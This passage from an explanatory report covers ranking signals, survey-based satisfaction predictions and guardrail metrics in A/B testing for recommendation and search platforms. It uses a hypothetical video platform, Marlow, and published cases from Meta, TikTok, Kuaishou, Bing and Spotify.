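Growth in uploads causes a separate problem. *After One-Click Video* (2026) considers a platform that tries out each new video on a small audience. Such a trial can measure the appeal of the cover and the first three seconds, but not the substance. In the paper's toy model, if new uploads triple and all the extra videos are mass-produced to pass the trial, good videos make up only about 7% of the top group. That figure is a worst case, since real mass producers will often fail the trial. Even without gaming, more uploads make the results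 depend more on luck. If Marlow spreads the same number of trial views over three times as many videos, each gets 33 views instead of 100, and the standard error of a 10% click rate rises from 3 percentage points to about 5.

None of this measures how much AI text reaches the top of search results. Google's guide lists several countermeasures, including a spam detection system called SpamBrain and systems that rank original reporting above pages that merely cite it. In 2022, Google introduced a "helpful content" system to favour pages written for people over those made mainly to attract search traffic, and in March 2024 it made this system part of its core ranking. The guide explains what these systems are for but doesn't show how well they work.

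Some video and social platforms require creators to disclose their use of AI. *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (2026) points out that the same AI-made item can get very different engagement depending on whether its creator discloses the AI use, conceals it or is caught by the platform. If the label drives viewers away, a creator who discloses AI use is at a disadvantage to one who hides it and isn't caught.

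### What secrecy costs honest publishers

Even when a platform keeps its ranking formula secret, publishers can infer what it rewards. The simulated publishers in *CHASE* see only which documents did well, not why. Real publishers usually get noisier information. A company with thousands of pages and a team of analysts can probably still make similar inferences, but someone with a single blog can't.

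Honest creators also act on rumours. *Reply, Delete, or Ignore?* cites research finding that some creators believe recommendation algorithms favour toxic comments, which gives them a reason to leave abuse on their pages whether or not they are right. Publishers that depend on a platform can lose their audience without knowing why. More than a dozen publishing executives told the *Journal* that, after years of shifting policies, Facebook's 2018 change had exhausted their patience.

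Immorlica and colleagues argue that publishing the metric might raise the quality of what users see, because creators would no longer have to work out how to game it. That follows from their model, but users aren't necessarily better off. In the table above, when tricks take no effort, quality rises from 0.14 to 0.67 but the user's utility falls from 0.08 to zero, because creators add enough tricks to cancel out the improvement.

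A platform can also disclose part of how its ranking works. Meta released categories covering the vast majority of the signals it then used to rank Feed posts from people's own networks in *How AI Influences What You See on Facebook and Instagram* (2023). Publishers can learn from such a list which signals count, but not how much a comment counts relative to a like.

Secrecy is easiest to defend for fraud detection. The patterns Marlow uses to recognise bought likes would be very useful to a click farm but are no use to someone who makes good videos. Secrecy is harder to defend for the length bonus, because creators would discover it anyway by comparing their own videos, and the large ones would discover it first. If announcing the bonus would fill Marlow's library with padding, hiding it will only delay the padding, and Marlow would do better to replace it.

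## Adding surveys and other signals to the ranking formula

If Marlow drops the length bonus, it needs a replacement. It can change the weights on the behaviours it already predicts, or add signals other than engagement, such as survey answers, requests to see less of something, and quality scores.

### What a change of weights does

TikTok's leaked formula, which Milli and colleagues quote, is a weighted sum like X's:

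score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(comment) + w₃ × E(playtime) + w₄ × P(play).

Each w is a weight, and E(playtime) is the expected viewing time.

Twitter published its ranking weights in March 2023. According to the NYU Center for Social Media and Politics' *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, a like counted half as much as a retweet, a reply 27 times as much, and a reply that the tweet's author answered 75 times as much. Twitter later replaced these weights. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* lists the new ones as 0.5 for a like, 1 for a retweet and 13.5 for a reply. According to helloai's *X just open sourced its algorithm*, a report from a user subtracted about 369. In xAI's *X Algorithm*, the 2026 code, one large neural network replaces hundreds of hand-made features. A like still counts for 0.5, while a reply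 now counts for 5 and a report for about −234.

*A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains that the formula multiplies each weight by one viewer's predicted chance of taking an action, and doesn't count the likes or reports a post already has. Reports are so rare that they need a large weight to affect the ranking. If a viewer has a 5% chance of liking a post and a 1 in 10,000 chance of reporting it, the like adds 0.025 to the score and the report subtracts about 0.023. Some users mistakenly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes because they divided the report weight, 234, by the like weight, 0.5.

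Here are two invented posts, scored on likes, replies and reports alone.

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Chance of a report | Score, revised 2023 weights | Score, 2026 weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Only idiots cycle to work" | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.0005 | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| How to mend a puncture | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.25 | 0.18 |

The insult comes first under the 2023 weights and second under the 2026 weights, because most of its score came from replies.

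Nobody has a reliable way to find the best weights. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarises a workshop of 18 people, including staff from seven large platforms. Platforms often want the weights that maximise retention, or how reliably people come back. But testing many sets of weights takes many large, long experiments, and past data mix the effect of the weights with differences between users. Participants agreed on the rule of thumb that actions that take effort or show intent, such as a long comment or a bookmark, matter more for retention. Effort doesn't reliably indicate goodwill, though, as Facebook learned when its 2018 formula rewarded angry comments.

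Platforms that drop engagement predictions altogether risk losing a lot of user time. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment in which a mostly chronological feed cut time spent by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. The ordinary feeds also used other signals, so the whole loss can't be attributed to removing engagement predictions. But it is large enough to explain why platforms add signals to the formula instead of replacing it.

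### Asking a few people and predicting for everyone

The most direct addition is to ask people about what they have just watched. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Chinese video platform Kuaishou does this. A small panel under the video asks "Are you satisfied with this video?" and lets people answer satisfied, dissatisfied or uncertain. Because the panel interrupts people, Kuaishou shows it on about 0.5% of views. People click on fewer than 2% of the panels, which gives Kuaishou less than one answer for every 10,000 views.

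Suppose Marlow's users play 100 million videos a day. At Kuaishou's rates, Marlow would get fewer than 10,000 answers a day about a library of 200 million videos. Almost no video would ever have enough answers to score it directly, and Ana's opinion of a video is weak evidence of what someone else would think. So the team trains a model to predict how each person would answer about each video, and uses the prediction in the formula. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already used surveys of this kind. YouTube said in 2021 that it had trained a model on its survey responses to predict responses for everyone.

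Yu, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *USM*, give TikTok's rule for adding the predictions:

final score = Σ wᵢ × P(survey answerᵢ) + other scores.

The weights can be negative for answers such as "I don't like it". In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues describe a more cautious rule from a video feed at Meta. It adds a fixed bonus, α, if the predicted chance p of a favourable answer is above 0.76, and subtracts β × (0.38 − p) if p is below 0.38. The score doesn't change between those limits, so uncertain predictions have no effect.

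Both rules would correct the ranking of Ana's three candidates if the predictions were perfect. The table uses a weight of 1.5 for TikTok's rule, and α = 0.25 and β = 0.5 for Meta's.

| Video | Old score | Predicted chance of "time well spent" | Score with TikTok's rule | Score with Meta's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dripping tap tutorial | 0.55 | 0.80 | 1.75 | 0.80 |
| Plumber teaser | 0.70 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.61 |
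| Waterworks documentary | 0.75 | 0.60 | 1.65 | 0.75 |

Real predictions are much worse. One platform at the workshop reported that its models' predictions typically have a correlation of about 0.2 with people's actual answers, so they explain about 4% of the variation. They can still be useful when there are many videos to choose from. If predictions and answers follow a normal distribution, the highest of 1,000 predictions should be about 3.2 standard deviations above average. The survey answers for that video should then be about 0.2 × 3.2 = 0.64 standard deviations above average, better than roughly three quarters of the library.

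### Training on very few answers

If Marlow trained one model on 10,000 survey answers and hundreds of millions of clicks, the clicks would determine nearly all of what it learned. Li and colleagues therefore give the survey answers their own small set of parameters, which the clicks can't alter. They train this part on pairs of videos, one with a better answer than the other. The penalty for each pair is

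−log σ(s₊ − s₋),

where s₊ is the model's score for the better video, s₋ is its score for the worse one, and σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If the scores are equal, the penalty is 0.69. It drops to 0.13 if the better video leads by 2 and rises to 2.13 if it trails by 2. A further penalty, which the researchers adapted from a method for training language models on human preferences, then pulls the main ranking towards the order in the survey answers.

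Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a simpler design for Reels, Facebook's short-video feed. In a random sample of viewing sessions, Meta asks viewers to rate how well a video matches their interests on a scale from 1 to 5. Engineers reduce the answers to two categories and train a small model to predict them from the main system's existing predictions of behaviour. This model needs relatively few answers because it only has to learn which combinations of predicted behaviour go with a good match. Meta uses its output to find candidate videos and in the final ranking.

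Meta reports that its previous rules for guessing viewers' interests had a precision of 48.3%, meaning that viewers agreed with fewer than half of the matches the rules identified. The survey model raised precision to 63.2% and raised recall, the share of true matches found, from 45.4% to 66.1%. Viewers still disagreed with more than a third of the new model's matches.

Survey data also go out of date, because people's interests change and so does the meaning of their actions. If Marlow's creators start asking for comments in every video, a comment becomes weaker evidence of satisfaction, but a model trained on last year's answers would still give it the same weight as before. Li and colleagues update their model continuously as answers arrive, which should eventually correct for these changes if the platform keeps asking and enough people keep answering.

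### Who answers, and when

People who answer surveys differ from those who ignore them. To correct for this, TikTok uses a second model to predict how likely each person is to answer. It then weights each answer by the inverse of that probability, as in the method described earlier for correcting clicks for position.

Suppose Marlow surveys 1,000 keen users, of whom 10% answer, and 1,000 reluctant users, of whom 2% answer. If 80% of the keen users and 50% of the reluctant ones are satisfied, Marlow gets 80 favourable answers out of 100 from the first group and 10 out of 20 from the second. The raw satisfaction rate is 90/120, or 75%. Weighting each answer by the inverse of its group's response rate gives (80/0.1 + 10/0.02)/2,000, or 65%, which is the true rate across all 2,000 users.

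The correction works only for differences that the second model can predict. If people in the same group answer mainly when a video has annoyed them, the weighted figure is still wrong. Yu and colleagues report that their correction helped most with users who were reluctant to answer the satisfaction survey. Among the quarter least likely to answer, the model's chance of ranking a random positive case above a random negative one rose from 71% to 85.5%. But they could check this only on reluctant users who did answer.

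The timing of the question also affects who gets counted. Kuaishou asks only after someone has watched seven seconds or half of the video, so that the answer reflects real experience of it. Someone who swipes away in disgust before then is never asked. The surveys in Bakhshi and colleagues' study appeared at random, including after videos people had skipped.

Yu and colleagues also acknowledge that some people tap an answer at random. If a fifth of Marlow's respondents chose randomly between two answers, the survey would show a satisfaction rate of 74% instead of 80% for the tutorial, and 26% instead of 20% for the teaser. Random answers alone wouldn't change the order, but Marlow would need more answers to detect the smaller gap.

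### The wording of the question

Workshop participants reported that people often give quite different answers when asked whether a post angers them and whether it would anger others. They also found that people rarely choose anything below 4 on a five-point scale. YouTube dealt with this by making most of the answer options superlatives, from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding".

Bakhshi and colleagues compared three survey questions in a video feed, using between 58,000 and 77,000 answers to each from 18 countries. The questions were whether the video had been worth the person's time, how well it matched their interests, and how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like it. The researchers then used a model to predict who would come back the next day. It was right for 78% of people without any survey answer and 83% with the answer about returning. The other two questions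 made no significant difference.

This is good evidence that the third question better predicts whether people return. That doesn't make it a better measure of value, since people can expect to return to something they would rather give up. Marlow's owners want time to feel well spent, so the question about worth is closer to their true objective, even though it predicts retention less well.

Companies can also choose a question to get a particular answer. Cunningham and colleagues say that a platform can try different wordings until it finds an innocuous one whose answers justify a controversial decision to demote some kind of content. They cite former Facebook employees who claimed that the company chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation. Answers to a question chosen this way give less independent support for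 the demotion.

### Results on live platforms

All the figures in this table come from the companies that run the platforms.

| Test | Design | Survey answers | Engagement and return | Complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, Kuaishou | 7 days, 5.1% of traffic, two parts of the app | Satisfied +0.93% and +0.53%; dissatisfied −0.65% and −1.13% | Watch time +0.56% and +0.46%; seven-day retention metric +0.04% in both | Not reported |
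| Meta, Facebook Reels | More than 10 million users | High ratings +5.4%; low ratings −6.84% | Total engagement +5.2% | Rule violations −0.34% |
| Bakhshi and colleagues, a Meta video feed | 14 days | Not reported | Sessions per user +0.03% | Reported content −1.36%; "not interested" −2.6% |
| Yu and colleagues, TikTok | A/B tests and launch | "Inappropriate" answers −2.06% | Not reported for the launch | Reports −1.75%; dislikes −2.57% |

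The survey results for Kuaishou and Reels are the least surprising, because each system had learned to predict answers to much the same question. The falls in reports and dislikes are better evidence, because the survey model was not directly trained to predict those behaviours. Kuaishou's new version differed from the old one in both model structure and its use of surveys, so the live test can't show how much the survey answers contributed.

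The effects on retention are tiny. Bakhshi and colleagues found a 0.03% gain in sessions, with a margin of error of 0.026 percentage points, so the true gain could be almost zero. An earlier TikTok experiment, which compared improved versions of its survey model over a longer period, found a gain of 0.01%. In 2024, Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence that survey predictions improved retention. The newer tests provide some evidence, but they covered short periods, and companies are more likely to publish tests that went well.

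Even large changes rarely affect people's satisfaction with a whole platform enough to measure. People's answers about a single video can improve when the system chooses a better video, but their answers about Facebook also reflect everything else they think of Facebook. The clearest benefits have been narrower. In a 15-day Facebook test in 2020, adding predictions of whether people would say political posts were worth their time reduced views of misinformation by 12%.

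### Negative signals and user controls

People can also tell a platform what they want without a survey, by pressing "not interested", blocking an account or changing a setting. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* approves of the high weight on negative feedback in Twitter's 2023 formula, because it lets people improve their feeds by marking what they don't want.

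Few people actively use the controls that platforms offer, apart from following accounts. Most workshop participants put the share of users who do below 10%. Facebook found in 2022 that people used negative reactions about 0.5% as often as positive ones. Default settings matter much more than the existence of a control. According to an internal Meta document quoted in a court case, 0.72% of people hid like counts when they had to choose to, but 35% left them hidden when that was the default. One platform increased the use of its controls up to tenfold with prompts and more visible buttons.

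Rare signals can still be valuable if a model learns from them, because its predictions can also benefit people who never give those signals. In 2022 Facebook trained a model to predict dislikes from light negative feedback, such as clicks on the X in the corner of a post. Adding its predictions to the ranking raised "worth your time" answers by 3.3% and reduced viral inflammatory content by 8–10%. Here, too, the survey was a separate check, because the model had learned from button presses, not survey answers.

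Anyone can use reports and blocks against somebody else. Organised groups report posts they disagree with, and platforms respond by capping the effect of these signals or giving more weight to users whose past reports proved reliable. Surveys have less of this problem when the platform picks respondents at random, because a group can't choose to be surveyed.

### Quality scores and slower gains

An item's quality score is the same for every viewer. It might come from paid judges, a model trained on their decisions, or a simple rule. Facebook, for example, has used a measure called click gap, which considers how much traffic a website gets from elsewhere. Such scores matter because quality and engagement often conflict. An internal Facebook analysis in 2019 found that items with higher predicted engagement were significantly more likely to be low quality by the company's own measure.

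Adding quality scores can reduce engagement at first and increase it later. Facebook removed some of these scores, including penalties for clickbait and pages full of adverts, for a random group of users. After a month, these users were more active by most measures, viewing about 0.4% more posts. After two years, they were less active than everyone else. When YouTube demoted "trashy" or tabloid-style videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and overtaken the comparison group's.

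A team that judged either change after two or three weeks would have made the wrong decision by its own standards. This trade-off isn't universal, since engagement rose immediately in most of the survey tests above. It seems most likely for content that people can't resist in the moment but later tire of. A later rise in activity also doesn't prove that users are better off, since habit can bring people back too.

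A publisher may care about the mix of items as well as the quality of each one. In *Normative Alignment of Recommender Systems via Internal Label Shift*, Kruse, Shimizu and colleagues adjust a news ranking towards the mix of categories that editors want. They multiply each article's predicted probability by the target share of its category divided by its current share, then rescale the probabilities to add up to 1. If opinion pieces get 2% of recommendations and the editors want 6%, their probabilities triple before rescaling. On past data from the Danish newspaper *Ekstra Bladet*, matching the editors' usual mix slightly improved the prediction of clicks, while aiming for equal shares generally made it worse. The paper doesn't show that the method works on live readers, and the method can't distinguish good opinion pieces from bad ones.

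### Predicted answers are proxies too

A predicted survey answer may miss the true objective because the answer doesn't reflect what the person values or because the prediction doesn't match the answer. Selecting the highest predictions will favour videos that the model overrates, just as selecting by clicks does. Meta's design makes this worse in one respect, because its survey model takes predictions of engagement as inputs. Creators can't answer the survey themselves, but they can raise the predicted answer by provoking behaviour that the model associates with good answers.

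Several signals are harder to exploit at once than one if their errors are independent. In the earlier normal example, where value and error each have a variance of 1, choosing the best of 1,000 videos by one signal gives an expected value of 2.3. Averaging four signals with independent errors raises it to 2.9, close to the 3.2 expected of the truly best video. But if the errors have a correlation of 0.8, averaging four signals gives only 2.4. A survey model built from engagement predictions probably shares many of their errors, so it adds less protection than an independent signal would.

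Creators don't have to exploit every signal either, because in a weighted sum a very high score on one signal makes up for a low score on another. They can concentrate on whichever signal gives the most points for the least effort. The eight-hour recording of rain from earlier gets 12 points from viewing time alone. With a weight of 1.5, the survey term can add at most 1.5 points to any video, so the tap tutorial would stay far behind even with the highest possible predicted survey score.

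The survey might not expose the recording either, because people who have fallen asleep don't answer questions, and those still awake may sincerely say they like the sound of rain. Marlow would do better to cap viewing time in the formula and require videos on the first screen to meet a minimum predicted satisfaction, however long people watch them. Creators of poor videos would then have to meet that minimum as well as attract clicks. Signals that require agreement among different kinds of people can make this even harder, because one angry crowd can't produce that agreement by itself. A 2020 Facebook study found that comments that appealed to a politically diverse audience tended to be of much higher quality than those that appealed to one side.

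Marlow can check for over-optimisation by keeping some randomly collected survey answers out of the training data. Suppose the model predicts that 80% of viewers will be satisfied with the top-ranked videos, but only 55% of those viewers say they are. The ranking is then favouring videos whose satisfaction rates the model overestimates, and Marlow should reduce the weight of the model's predictions in the formula or retrain the model. It should also ask some of the viewers a differently worded question, since repeating the original would not reveal whether that question was badly chosen.

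## Testing changes against guardrail metrics

Marlow has to decide which ranking changes to release, and a test that measures the wrong thing can lead it to approve a faulty one. At Bing, a bug in one experiment gave users very poor search results. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) reports that distinct queries per user rose by over 10% and revenue per user by over 30%.

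A bug in Bing made the first search results useless, so people had to search again. They also clicked on more adverts, which had become more relevant by comparison. Bing's executives had two main long-term goals, a larger share of all queries and more revenue per search, so the bug appeared to be a big success. Kohavi and colleagues compare it to a shop that raises its prices and takes more money at first, but gradually loses customers.

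### Why Bing chose sessions per user

Kohavi and colleagues split the number of queries into three factors:

queries per month = users × sessions per user × queries per session.

A session starts with a query and ends after 30 minutes without activity. The number of users isn't a useful metric in a test because the experimenters set the size of each group. Queries per session can rise because people are struggling or fall because they have given up, so a team should try to reduce it only if people still finish their tasks. The team should try to increase sessions per user, since satisfied people come back more often.

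Suppose 1,000 people average 10 sessions a month with 2 queries in each, for a total of 20,000 queries. A bug that raises queries per session to 2.2 increases the monthly total to 22,000 at first. If the frustrated users later cut back to 8 sessions a month, the total drops to 17,600. A short test might show only the rise in queries, but sessions per user would start to fall as soon as people began to stay away.

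Sessions per user is still a proxy. Someone who gives up on a search and tries again an hour later adds a session, just like someone who comes back because the first search went well.

### Building an overall evaluation criterion

Bing made sessions per user a key part of its overall evaluation criterion (OEC), the metric or combination of metrics that a team agrees on before an A/B test to decide which version wins. Agreeing in advance matters because most Microsoft teams compute hundreds of metrics per experiment, and a few will look good by luck.

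Kohavi, Tang and Xu (2020) write in *Introduction and Motivation*, the first chapter of their textbook on A/B testing, that an overall evaluation criterion (OEC) should be measurable within a week or two, sensitive enough to show differences, and predictive of long-term goals. Profit fails the last requirement because a company can increase it for a while by raising prices. Bing's OEC weighs revenue against several measures of user experience.

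Marlow might use

OEC = 3 × change in days active + 1 × change in satisfaction + 0.5 × change in revenue,

with every change in per cent. A change that adds 10% to revenue and cuts satisfaction by 3% then scores 5 − 3 = 2 and wins. As in a ranking formula, a big enough gain in one term pays for a loss in another. Marlow could give satisfaction a much larger weight, or it could take satisfaction out of the bargaining and set a limit on how far it may fall.

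### Choosing guardrails

Such a limit makes satisfaction a guardrail metric, one that a team isn't trying to improve with a particular change but doesn't want to harm. Spotify's *What is a Guardrail Metric?* lists common types: speed and crashes, use of other parts of the product, revenue, and signs of dissatisfaction such as calls to customer support. Small losses are often acceptable. For example, almost any new feature slows a web page slightly, so a guardrail on loading time has to allow for that.

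Sessions per user makes a better guardrail than a target, since it seldom rises in a short test but can easily fall. Guardrails also stop teams from taking users from one another. A Spotify team trying to increase music listening can use podcast listening as a guardrail, in case people are just switching from podcasts to music. Airbnb built a system for the same purpose (InfoQ, 2021). The system escalates a change if another team's metric falls too far, and separately checks statistical power, the chance that a test will detect a real effect. Microsoft advises teams to compute the same core metrics in every experiment, since a team can't always predict what its change will break.

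### Why "no significant harm" can be false comfort

The simplest guardrail rule approves a change unless the test shows a significant effect. *Neutral Is Not Free* (2026), by Alcain, Kang and colleagues at Meta, reports that most experimentation platforms use this rule for changes that should make no difference to users, such as software upgrades. The rule works badly when data are scarce, because a noisy test rarely shows a significant effect.

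*A Dirty Dozen* (Dmitriev, Gupta and colleagues, 2017), a collection of misread experiments at Microsoft, describes a test on the MSN home page. Page views per user rose by 0.5%, which was not statistically significant. A real change of that size would have mattered to the business, but the test could reliably detect only changes of 7.8% or more. The team therefore couldn't conclude that page views had stayed the same.

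Suppose Marlow uses survey satisfaction as a guardrail. As before, 1% of users answer the survey, and 60% of those say their time was well spent. In a test on a million users, split evenly between the two versions, the estimated percentage change in satisfaction has a standard error of 1.6%. A change that cuts satisfaction by 3% would show no significant effect about 55% of the time.

A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof. The team first sets a margin, the largest loss it is willing to accept, and releases the change only if the data rule out anything worse. At the 5% level, this means

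estimated change − 1.645 × standard error > −margin.

Here are three possible results for Marlow with a margin of 3%.

| Users in the test | Estimated change in satisfaction | 95% interval | "No significant effect" rule | Non-inferiority test | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0% | −10.1% to +10.1% | Pass | Fail | 2.1% |
| 1 million | −2.0% | −5.2% to +1.2% | Pass | Fail | 2.1% |
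| 10 million | −1.2% | −2.2% to −0.2% | Fail | Pass | 1.2% |

The simple rule allows the two changes that might be seriously harmful and blocks the one that almost certainly worsens the guardrail metric by less than 3%. Teams that use the rule have no reason to collect more data, since a larger test only makes the rule harder to pass.

But non-inferiority tests need a lot of data. In the million-user test, a completely harmless change would pass only 58% of the time, and Marlow would need about 1.8 million users to raise that to 80%. Alcain and colleagues say that practitioners often abandon these tests for this reason and return to the simple rule. The margin is also hard to choose. Spotify warns that inexperienced teams tend to set it so tight that it blocks good features or so loose that it lets real harm through.

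The last column of the table shows the alternative that Alcain and colleagues propose:

expected loss = chance of harm × average size of the harm if there is any.

For an estimate m with standard error s, the expected loss is s × φ(m/s) − m × Φ(−m/s), where φ is the height of the standard normal curve and Φ is the area to its left. The smallest test has an estimate of zero, but its expected loss is the same as the million-user test's because much larger losses remain possible. A manager can weigh an expected loss of 2.1% of satisfaction against the benefit of an upgrade more easily than a verdict of "not significant".

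The formula assumes that every size of effect is equally likely before the test. Most changes do very little, so it probably exaggerates the risk in very small tests. Alcain and colleagues suggest using the results of past launches to correct this. Their evidence for the rule is thin. They compared it with an expert committee's decisions on 17 past experiments, three of which the committee had blocked. A limit of 1% matched all 17 decisions, but on experiments they hadn't used to tune the rule, it caught two of the three blocked ones. A simpler rule based only on the chance of harm did equally well. The committee's decisions also don't show what happened to users.

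### More guardrails, more false alarms

Every extra guardrail covers another kind of harm and adds another chance of a false alarm. If each of m independent metrics has a 5% chance of showing harm where there is none, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95ᵐ.

The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of metrics. This keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at about 5%, but each metric then needs stronger evidence before it raises an alarm. The last column shows how the correction affects the chance of detecting a real harm that an uncorrected test would detect 80% of the time.

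| Guardrails | Chance of a false alarm, uncorrected | Chance of detecting the harm, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14% | 64% |
| 10 | 40% | 46% |
| 25 | 72% | 35% |

With 25 guardrails, Marlow would need more than twice as many users to get back to 80%. A short list of guardrails that matter is therefore usually better than a long one. Metrics that rise and fall together produce fewer false alarms than the table suggests, but treating metrics as independent may be a fair approximation. At Spotify, the average correlation between metrics within an experiment was only 0.09.

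When guardrails use non-inferiority tests, a harmless change has to pass every one of them. If it has an 80% chance of passing each of ten independent guardrails, it will pass all ten only 11% of the time. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) shows that these tests don't need a stricter significance level, because a change that really harms a metric by more than the allowed margin has at most a 5% chance of passing that guardrail, however many others there are. But each test needs more power. For a good change to have an 80% chance of passing ten guardrails and improving one success metric, each test needs a power of 1 − 0.2/11, or about 98%. That takes about 2.3 times as many users as a power of 80%.

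### How Spotify decides

Schultzberg and colleagues also describe Spotify's rule for releasing a change. At least one success metric must improve significantly, the results must rule out a loss beyond the margin set for each guardrail metric, no metric may get significantly worse, and the experiment must pass quality checks.

*Nobody Puts Bonferroni in a Corner* (Schultzberg, 2026) applied the conditions on success metrics and guardrails to 1,296 recent Spotify experiments, including rollouts that had only guardrails. The median experiment had two success metrics and four guardrails. With a Bonferroni correction for the success metrics, 23.1% of the comparisons qualified for release, compared with 32.3% without it. Some of the extra releases would have been lucky results, though the data can't show how many.

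Spotify requires teams to use certain guardrails when they test changes to shared parts of its app, such as the mobile home screen, where 58 teams ran 520 experiments in 2025. A neutral result can still be falsely reassuring. According to InfoQ (2025), Spotify classes a neutral result with too little data on any key metric as "unpowered" and doesn't count the team as having learned anything from it.

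Spotify's best-known figure overstates how often guardrails prevented harm. Rydberg (2026), in *42% of Spotify experiments get rolled back. That's the point*, writes that Spotify rolls back 42% of experiments after guardrails detect harm. But according to Spotify's own page on guardrails, this figure includes experiments in which the success metric didn't improve. The figure also appears on a site that sells Spotify's testing software.

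### Metrics that move for the wrong reason

Even with plenty of data, a guardrail can signal a problem when there is none. In another MSN test, links on the home page opened in a new tab instead of the same one, and the page's average loading time rose by 8.3%. This happened because people switched tabs instead of returning with the back button, which reloaded the page quickly. Suppose 80 ordinary loads take 2 seconds each and 20 quick reloads take 1 second each. The average is 1.8 seconds. Without the reloads, it is 2 seconds, or 11% more, although no load takes any longer.

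Other ratios can mislead in the same way. When MSN moved a group of links higher up its home page, their click rate fell by 40% even though clicks rose by 74%, because the number of times people saw the links rose by 200%. Dmitriev and colleagues therefore recommend showing the numerator and denominator alongside every ratio. They judged the change a success because clicks on the whole page held steady and revenue rose, but those results don't show whether readers preferred the new order.

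Sometimes the data leave out the people a change affects most. When MSN added four slides to a slideshow of 12, engagement appeared to drop because some people clicked through so many slides that a filter classified them as bots and removed them. One sign of the problem was that the new version had fewer users than a random split should have given it. After the team adjusted the filter, the test showed a large increase in engagement.

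An average can also hide harm. Bing tested a new way of choosing adverts that was supposed to raise revenue without showing more adverts. Revenue rose by 2.3% and the number of adverts per page fell by 0.6%. But the fall came entirely from pages that people had returned to with the back button. On the first page of results after a search, the number of adverts had risen by 0.3%. First pages matter more, so Bing concluded that the new method had missed its goal.

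### Results that look too good

Most people check a result for mistakes when it is bad but not when it is good. Twyman's law, that any figure that looks interesting or different is usually wrong, is a reason to check unusually good results too.

In a test on MSN's home page, Microsoft replaced a button for the Outlook website with one that opened the computer's mail app. Clicks on the button rose by 28%, and clicks on the button next to it rose by 27%. But measures of satisfaction and retention did not change significantly, and the extra clicks declined from day to day. Dmitriev and colleagues think that confused people kept pressing the button because they expected it to work as before. Microsoft stopped the test early. In the Windows Store, views of one type of page rose by 10% because the pages were blank and people kept trying to open them.

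Microsoft now has automatic alerts that can shut down an experiment after a large unexpected change in either direction. But such a change can be a real improvement. In 2012 a Bing developer tried longer headlines on adverts, and within hours an alert warned that revenue was too high. Revenue had risen by 12%, worth over $100 million a year in the United States, without significant harm to the main measures of user experience, and repeated tests confirmed the increase. Engineers looking only at revenue could not have distinguished this change from the bug that raised revenue by 30%.

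Repeating an experiment also guards against chance results. One Bing experiment improved a key measure of satisfaction with a p-value of 0.029, meaning that a change with no effect would produce a result at least that extreme 2.9% of the time. Bing repeated the experiment with twice as much traffic and found no significant change. Bing's relevance team, which has several hundred people, aims to raise its overall evaluation criterion (OEC) by 2% a year and counts only the gains measured in repeat tests.

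Twyman's law matters most when reviewers can accept a failed guardrail in exchange for a large gain. *AgentX* (2026) describes software agents that develop and test changes to a commercial recommender. When a change fails a guardrail, the system refers it to human reviewers, who can still approve it if the harm is moderate and the gain is large enough. This avoids discarding good ideas over a small loss. But the Bing bug also came with a very large gain, so reviewers should find out what caused the gain before approving the change.

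### What guardrails miss

A guardrail protects only what a team measures. Marlow has no record of how well its viewers sleep, so a change that keeps them up an hour later could pass every test. Bing's metric, sessions per user, has a similar gap. Kohavi and colleagues assume that a better search engine will attract more users, but an experiment can't measure whether it does.

Guardrails also miss small losses that add up over many releases. If thirty changes each reduce satisfaction by 0.3%, the total loss is about 9%, but even a test on all ten million users would find each one significant only about 8% of the time. Repeated attempts also make a harmful change more likely to pass. A change right at the limit of a non-inferiority margin has a 5% chance of passing, but if a team tries five slightly different versions, the chance that at least one passes is about 23%. Alcain and colleagues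 warn that platforms can steadily get worse in this way even though every release has passed its guardrails.

Marlow could add up the thirty estimates to look for a total loss. The sum would have a standard error of about 2.8%, small enough to detect a 9% loss. But because the changes were selected as winners, luck would make the total look better than it was. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025), a paper from Netflix, uses many past experiments to estimate what each rule for choosing winners would have achieved in total, correcting for this kind of luck. Teams can also keep some users on an older version for months and compare them with everyone else.

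Effects on people outside the test group are the hardest to detect. If a new comment box makes some of Marlow's users ruder, people in both the test and control groups will read their comments. Satisfaction could fall equally in both groups, and comparing them would show no harm. *Bias-Aware Guardrail Selection Under Network Interference* (2026) uses simulations to test a rule for choosing between possible changes when users affect one another. The rule can reject all of them, and is meant to ensure that no more than 5% of the changes it selects break the guardrail.

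Engineers can also test a change on a whole market at once. Before Google released a new way of ranking adverts in 2011, it ran some long experiments in particular markets to study the effects on advertisers. Marlow could release its comment box in a few countries and compare them with others. Nearly everyone who reads the rude comments would then be in the test group, and creators would have a reason to respond. But with only a few countries to compare, each with its own holidays and news, Marlow could detect only large effects.

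## Finding short-term metrics that predict long-term value

A harmful change can pass every guardrail if the harm appears only after the test ends. Suppose a new version of Marlow raises viewing by 2% per user. For the first month, people leave at the usual rate of 2% a month, but then they tire of the new feed and the rate rises to 2.5%. A two-week test would show only the gain. Among existing users, total viewing would fall below the old version's during the fifth month and be about 3.6% lower after a year.

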